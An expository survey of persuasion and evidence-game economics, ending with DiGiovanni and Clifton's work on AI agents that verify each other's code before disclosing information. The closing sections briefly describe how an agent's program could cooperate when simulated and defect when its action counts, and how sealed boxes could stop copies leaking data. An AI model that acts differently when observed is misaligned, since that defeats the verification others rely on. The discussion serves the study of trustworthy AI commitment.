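In the example with v = √q, a sender with no hint would stay silent and get 0.67. With a hint, she gets 0.55 or 0.71, for an average of 0.63. Alonso and Câmara (2017, published 2018) prove in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts* that private information never raises the sender's expected payoff if a fully revealing test is available. This holds for any preferences and any kind of private information.

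An uninformed sender can imitate an informed one. She can use the fully revealing test to generate an artificial hint that is "good" with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 4/11 in state 0, matching the real hint. She then applies whichever test the informed sender would have chosen after that hint. The receiver ends up with each belief as often as with the real hint, so the sender gets the same 0.63. She can get more than that by staying silent.

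If full disclosure is optimal under ex ante commitment, a private hint about the state doesn't hurt the sender either. Alonso and Câmara's result gives the upper bound needed for the averaging argument used for evidence games, so each type gets her full-disclosure payoff, provided that the receiver accepts proof. For example, with v = q², the sender gets 0.45 on average with or without the hint. The argument also works with more than two states and with payoffs that don't rise with the receiver's belief.

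Private information can help the sender when no available test reveals the whole state. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a defendant has a secret account in country A or country B, and the money in it is either legal or corrupt. All four combinations are equally likely, and the judge convicts only if he is certain of guilt. The prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country. If she has to guess which, she wins a conviction 25% of the time. If a private source tells her where the account is, she wins one 50% of the time. She would have learned the country from either investigation, so the source helps only because she hears from it before choosing which banks to investigate.

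Alonso and Câmara use this distinction to show that private information can't help the sender, whatever the two parties' preferences, if and only if it is sequentially redundant. This means that for every rule she might use to choose a test based on her information, some available test is at least as informative as her information and the chosen test together. The prosecutor's source fails this condition because no single investigation covers both countries.

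The same expert can help one seller and hurt another. Alonso and Câmara consider a shop that sells three brands of phone and earns 12 per sale on brand C and 10 on A or B. One customer in five is best suited to C. The rest are split equally between A and B, and only half of them would find the phone worth its price. A customer buys C only if he is sure it suits him best, but he may buy A or B despite some doubt. An expert salesperson can tell which brand suits a customer, but not whether he would find A or B worth the price.

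| Tests that the shop can offer | Profit per customer without an expert | Profit per customer with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test covers the value of A or of B, but not both | 5 | 7.4 |
| A test can reveal everything | 7.5 | 7.4 |

In the first row, the expert picks the right test for each customer. In the second, a shop without an expert recommends A or B to customers best suited to C. Including these customers makes the recommendation more credible, so the shop can also sell to more customers for whom the phone isn't worth its price. An expert who sees that a customer is suited to C would rather tell him so and earn 12 than recommend A or B and earn 10, but the recommendation of A or B then persuades fewer of the other customers. Alonso and Câmara conclude that such a shop gains from hiring non-experts and limiting their training.

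## What if the receiver can use the information against the sender?

Suppose the sender is now a buyer who knows what a good is worth to her, and the receiver is the seller, who sets the price. Her value is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the good costs him nothing. If she reveals her value, he charges exactly that and she gains nothing. If she says nothing, he can charge 1 and always sell, or charge 2 and sell half the time. He earns 1 on average either way, so he is willing to charge 1. The good is worth 1.5 to her on average, so at that price she gains 1/2 on average.

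To apply the belief test, let q be the probability that her value is 2. If q is at most 1/2, the seller charges 1 and her expected payoff v(q) is q. If q is higher, he charges 2 and she gets 0. She also gets 0 whenever he is certain of her value, so full disclosure is optimal only if v(q) ≤ 0 at every belief. This condition fails whenever 0 < q ≤ 1/2. Since she can always refuse to buy, no policy gives her less than 0, so no policy is worse for her than full disclosure.

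### When no type wants to be known

In the evidence games considered so far, the truth usually hurt some types and helped others. Here, proof helps neither type of buyer. Ali and colleagues study evidence games with this feature. The sender can make any true statement about which types she might be, and the receiver then chooses an action, such as a price or a menu of insurance contracts. They make three assumptions:

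1. No type gains by proving exactly who she is. Whatever the receiver believes, as long as he allows for her true type, his response is at least as good for her as his response to proof.
2. Every statement has a worst-case type, which no one else able to make the statement wants to be mistaken for.
3. Types are spread continuously, so none has positive probability. The receiver's best payoff changes continuously with his belief, and a small change in belief is enough to break a tie between his best responses in either direction.

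The first assumption doesn't depend on money changing hands. Ali and colleagues also consider a proposer who wants the policy to be as high as possible and a vetoer who can keep the status quo, 0. If the vetoer's ideal policy is 3, she will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. A proposer who knows this proposes 6, which leaves the vetoer no better off than under the status quo, even though both wanted a policy above 0.

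No type strictly gains from proof, so unravelling never starts and complete concealment is an equilibrium. For example, if the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the seller charges a silent buyer 1/2. A buyer with a higher value would lose by proving it, and one with a lower value gets 0 either way.

Full disclosure is an equilibrium too. If the seller expects every buyer to prove her value, he can attribute any vague statement to the highest value it allows and charge that amount. Each buyer then gains nothing whether she is vague or proves her value, so she is willing to prove it.

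There are also equilibria with partial disclosure. Suppose that buyers state only whether their value is at least 1/2. The seller charges 1/2 to those who say it is and 1/4 to the rest. A buyer with a high value would like to pay 1/4 but can't truthfully say that her value is below 1/2.

| What the seller learns about the value | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact size | 0 | 0.500 |
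| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Whether it is at least 1/2 | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| What the buyer's best policy under commitment reveals | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Stating whether the value is at least 1/2 benefits both parties compared with silence, because the seller charges less when the value is lower, which brings in buyers who would otherwise not have bought. The last row follows from a 2015 result by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris. The seller can always earn 0.25 by ignoring what he learns, and the two can share at most 0.5, the average value of the good, so the buyer can get at most 0.25. She gets this much if each message pools low values with just enough high ones that the seller is still willing to charge the lowest value in the pool.

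Without the second assumption, full disclosure may not be an equilibrium. In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, the state is uniform between 0 and 1. The receiver takes action 1 if he knows the state is below 1/2 and action 2 if he knows it is above. Action 2 gives every sender type 1/2, while action 1 gives low types 0 and high types 1, so each group would gain from being mistaken for the other. If the receiver responds to silence with action 1, high types prefer silence to proving their type, and if he responds with action 2, low types do. If he randomises, both do, so no response to silence makes every type willing to prove her type.

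### Equilibria that match commitment

Ali and colleagues' main theorem is that, under the three assumptions, evidence games and information design yield virtually the same payoffs. For any disclosure policy a committed sender could choose and any margin of error, however small, the evidence game has an equilibrium in which both parties' average payoffs are within that margin of what they would get under the policy if the receiver responded optimally.

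The proof has two steps. The first step covers policies that divide the types into finitely many pools without randomizing any type between pools. In the evidence game, each type can state which pool she belongs to, and no type outside the pool can make that statement. If the receiver hears anything else, he attributes it to the worst-case type. By the second assumption, a sender who deviates then gets no more than she would if the receiver knew her type. By the first assumption, that is no more than she gets in her pool, so she has no reason to deviate.

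The second step deals with policies that randomise. An uncommitted sender won't randomise between messages unless she is indifferent between them. But if types are spread continuously, one can divide them into tiny groups and assign each group to a single pool, in the proportions that the random policy requires. The receiver's beliefs, and hence the payoffs, are then almost the same as under the random policy.

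This step fails if single types have substantial probability. Suppose the buyer values the good at 2 with probability 75% and at 1 with probability 25%. If she discloses nothing, the seller charges 2. If she could commit to a disclosure policy, she would send the same message whenever her value is 1 and a third of the time when it is 2. The seller would be willing to charge 1 after that message, and the buyer would get 0.25 on average. Without commitment, a buyer with a value of 2 would always send a message that gets the lower price, and the seller would raise the price. The buyer then gets 0 in every equilibrium.

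Now suppose that the high values differ slightly and are spread evenly between 2 and 2.03. The 25 buyers with low values and 25 of those with high values can truthfully say that their value is "either 1 or between 2 and 2.01". The seller earns as much by charging them 1 as by charging 2, and the other buyers can't make the statement. The average payoff is again about 0.25. Titova and Zhang's prosecutor used small differences among innocent defendants in the same way.

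The theorem also bears on a difficulty that Bergemann and Morris raised about the best policy for consumers. Somebody would have to know every consumer's valuation and commit to a policy for all of them, but consumers might not tell that person the truth. In the evidence game, consumers disclose directly to the seller. But they need evidence for unusual claims such as the one above, and Ali and colleagues see a role for intermediaries in producing it.

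Commitment therefore adds almost nothing to the best that the sender can achieve. The same was true when full disclosure was optimal, but then every equilibrium gave her the commitment payoff. Here, equilibria range from nearly the best policy to the worst, so commitment could still help her avoid a bad one. In the abstract of their January 2026 revision, Ali and colleagues emphasise that evidence can empower a sender whose counterpart holds the bargaining power. But evidence can also hurt her, since in the uniform example a buyer who cannot prove her value would get 0.125, while one who can may end up in the equilibrium that gives her 0.

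### Which equilibrium should one expect?

Ali and colleagues also apply their theorem to insurance. Since 2008, United States law has prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. If customers could disclose partial results, they might get nearly the best terms that any disclosure policy would give them. But they might also reach an equilibrium in which everyone has to disclose everything, and then a ban on disclosure would make them better off.

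Fewer equilibria remain if we assume that people tell the whole truth when they have nothing to lose by it. Ali and colleagues model this by giving the buyer a vanishingly small reward for proving her value. The equilibrium in which all buyers stay silent then disappears, because those who would not buy at 1/2 prefer to prove their value and buy at a price equal to it. Trade always takes place in the remaining equilibria, so they are all efficient. But they include both full disclosure and equilibria that give the buyer close to 0.25, so the assumption doesn't determine how much the seller takes.

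In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) use a criterion that can rule out full disclosure. They reject an equilibrium if some group of sender types could announce a joint change of messages that only they are able and willing to join, and that would benefit them all if the receiver interpreted it correctly.

In their example, an incumbent who cares only about being re-elected knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, and the two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the better-suited challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent says nothing and the voter learns nothing from that, the voter re-elects him. There is also an equilibrium in which he always reveals the truth and loses, but it requires the voter to respond to silence by assigning a probability of at least 0.9 to one of the two cases.

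That belief is hard to justify, because an incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases. If he announced that he would reveal nothing whatever the truth is, and the voter believed him, he would gain in either case, so only the equilibrium with silence survives. Gieczewski and Titova assume that the sender's preferences over the receiver's responses don't depend on her type, so their results don't apply directly to the buyer, who gains more from a low price when her value is high.

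### Disclosure on conditions

Vagueness protects the sender but may prevent decisions that would benefit both sides. If the receiver could commit to not exploiting what he learns, the sender could safely tell him more. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study players who disclose only to those who have made such a commitment.

They build on Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code and act for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Then both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because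 the other's program would defect.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information that players can prove. Each player learns her type and then submits a device, which is a binding rule that responds to the other players' devices. It determines both her action and whom she tells her type. The model assumes that:

- players can at least prove their exact type or disclose nothing;
- they share a common prior and a trustworthy random signal, which lets them coordinate;
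- each device can recognise which devices the others have submitted.

Let x_j(t) be what player j expects from an agreement if her type is t. Let τ be a punishment policy, a plan that the other players carry out if she submits the wrong device. The agreement is interim individually rational if, for each player j, there is some τ such that

x_j(t) ≥ E[u_j(a,τ) | t] for every type t and every action a,

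where u_j is her payoff and the expectation is over the other players' types and actions. The right-hand side, at her best action, is her punishment payoff. The same τ has to work against all her types, so the others don't need to know her type to punish her. They can use what they know about each other, but they must not reveal it to her, because the formula assumes that she remains uncertain.

By the theorem, players can obtain a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. To support such an agreement, each player submits a device that discloses her type only to players who have also submitted their prescribed devices. If everyone submits the prescribed device, they all learn each other's types and carry out the agreement. If one player submits something else, the others punish her without telling her anything, and she gains nothing by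 deviating.

An efficient agreement, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without hurting someone else, may give a player less than her punishment payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore go too far when they write that the equilibrium payoffs include all efficient ones. But some efficient agreement always qualifies if the original game has an equilibrium without disclosure. That equilibrium already gives each player at least her punishment payoff, since the other players' strategies can serve as the punishment. If its outcome is inefficient for some combination of types, one can replace it with an outcome that helps someone and hurts nobody.

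### Two countries and a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the theorem with a model of war adapted from Slantchev and Tarar (2011). Country 1 offers to divide a territory worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a vulnerability in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army would discover where.

The original example doesn't specify numbers, so suppose that country 2 is strong with probability 1/4, that it would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 then expects 0.7 from war if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Whether or not there is a war, country 1 can launch a sneak attack. If it strikes country 2's weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2. If it strikes the wrong place, it loses 0.2, so it won't attack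 without knowing where the weak point is.

Without disclosure, country 1 offers 0.1. A weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 gets 0.70 on average, compared with only 0.3 if it made an offer that both types would accept. War therefore breaks out a quarter of the time, although both sides would prefer to divide the territory peacefully.

Unconditional disclosure doesn't help. If a strong country 2 admits inspectors, country 1 offers 0.7, just enough to avoid war, and then strikes the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 0.5 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

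With conditional disclosure, country 2 can admit inspectors only if country 1's device offers 0.8 to a strong opponent and 0.1 to a weak one, and never attacks. The two countries then avoid war.

| | Country 1's average payoff | Country 2's payoff if weak | Country 2's payoff if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.700 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unconditional disclosure by both types | 0.850 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
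| Conditional disclosure | 0.725 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Punishment for the wrong device | 0.550 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row shows why neither side deviates. If country 1 submits a different device, country 2 discloses nothing and fights whether it is strong or weak, so country 1 gets 0.55. If country 2 deviates, country 1 offers nothing and attacks one of the two places at random. The attack lowers country 1's payoff by 0.05 on average, but its device commits it to attacking.

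It also matters that a country that deviates doesn't learn the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast their devices with those that Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012, which disclose unconditionally. Under unconditional disclosure, Country 1 would know the weak point even after deviating, and a sneak attack would raise its punishment payoff from 0.55 to 0.65. This would rule out agreements that give it less than 0.65.

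The agreement also depends on country 2 being able to prove its type. A weak country 2 would like to pass for a strong one, since that would raise its share from 0.1 to 0.8. In Forges's 2013 model of commitment, on which the theorem builds, players can't prove their types, so agreements must give them no reason to lie. An agreement with no war or attacks would then have to give both types of country 2 the same share on average. A strong country 2 must get at least 0.6, which would leave country 1 at most 0.4, less than its punishment payoff of 0.55, so no such agreement is possible.

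*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the paper, presents cases like this one as evidence that the ability to disclose unconditionally isn't enough, even though it often leads to full disclosure by unravelling. But partial disclosure may sometimes be enough. If inspectors could verify the army's strength without discovering the weak point, country 2 could safely let them in, and country 1 would offer a strong opponent enough to avoid war.

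### Programs that inspect one another

A program that cooperates only with particular other programs is fragile, because it would punish a program that behaves the same way but has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that simulates the other players' programs and checks whether they would disclose and keep to the agreement. If each program simulates the others, the simulations could continue forever. To prevent this, the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal ensures that all copies do so together.

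A player can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but only slightly. If u is the highest payoff in the game, nobody can gain more than

u[(1 − ε)^(−2) − 1]

by submitting a different program. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of u. The programs also can't tell how deep in a chain of simulations they are. Otherwise, a player could submit one that cooperates when simulated and defects when its action counts.

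DiGiovanni and Clifton study this problem because AI agents may come to make strategic decisions for people, and rational agents with private information can fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them. Computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work and at making conditional commitments. The theorem gives an upper bound on what such agents could achieve without a trusted third party. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an idealised standard, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability it requires.

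They acknowledge that an agent has to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and that sharing the code may expose private information the agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions. They suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other fully but can report only what their devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

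How to implement the program in machine learning is also an open question, although DiGiovanni and Clifton think that neural networks could learn the parts that make decisions. A network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers may be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

Even agents that can verify each other have to settle on an agreement. In the example of the buyer whose value is 1 or 2, either side can threaten not to trade, which would leave both with 0, so the theorem allows any price between 0 and her value. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents may fail to cooperate if several efficient agreements are arguably fair and the agents' devices commit them to different ones.
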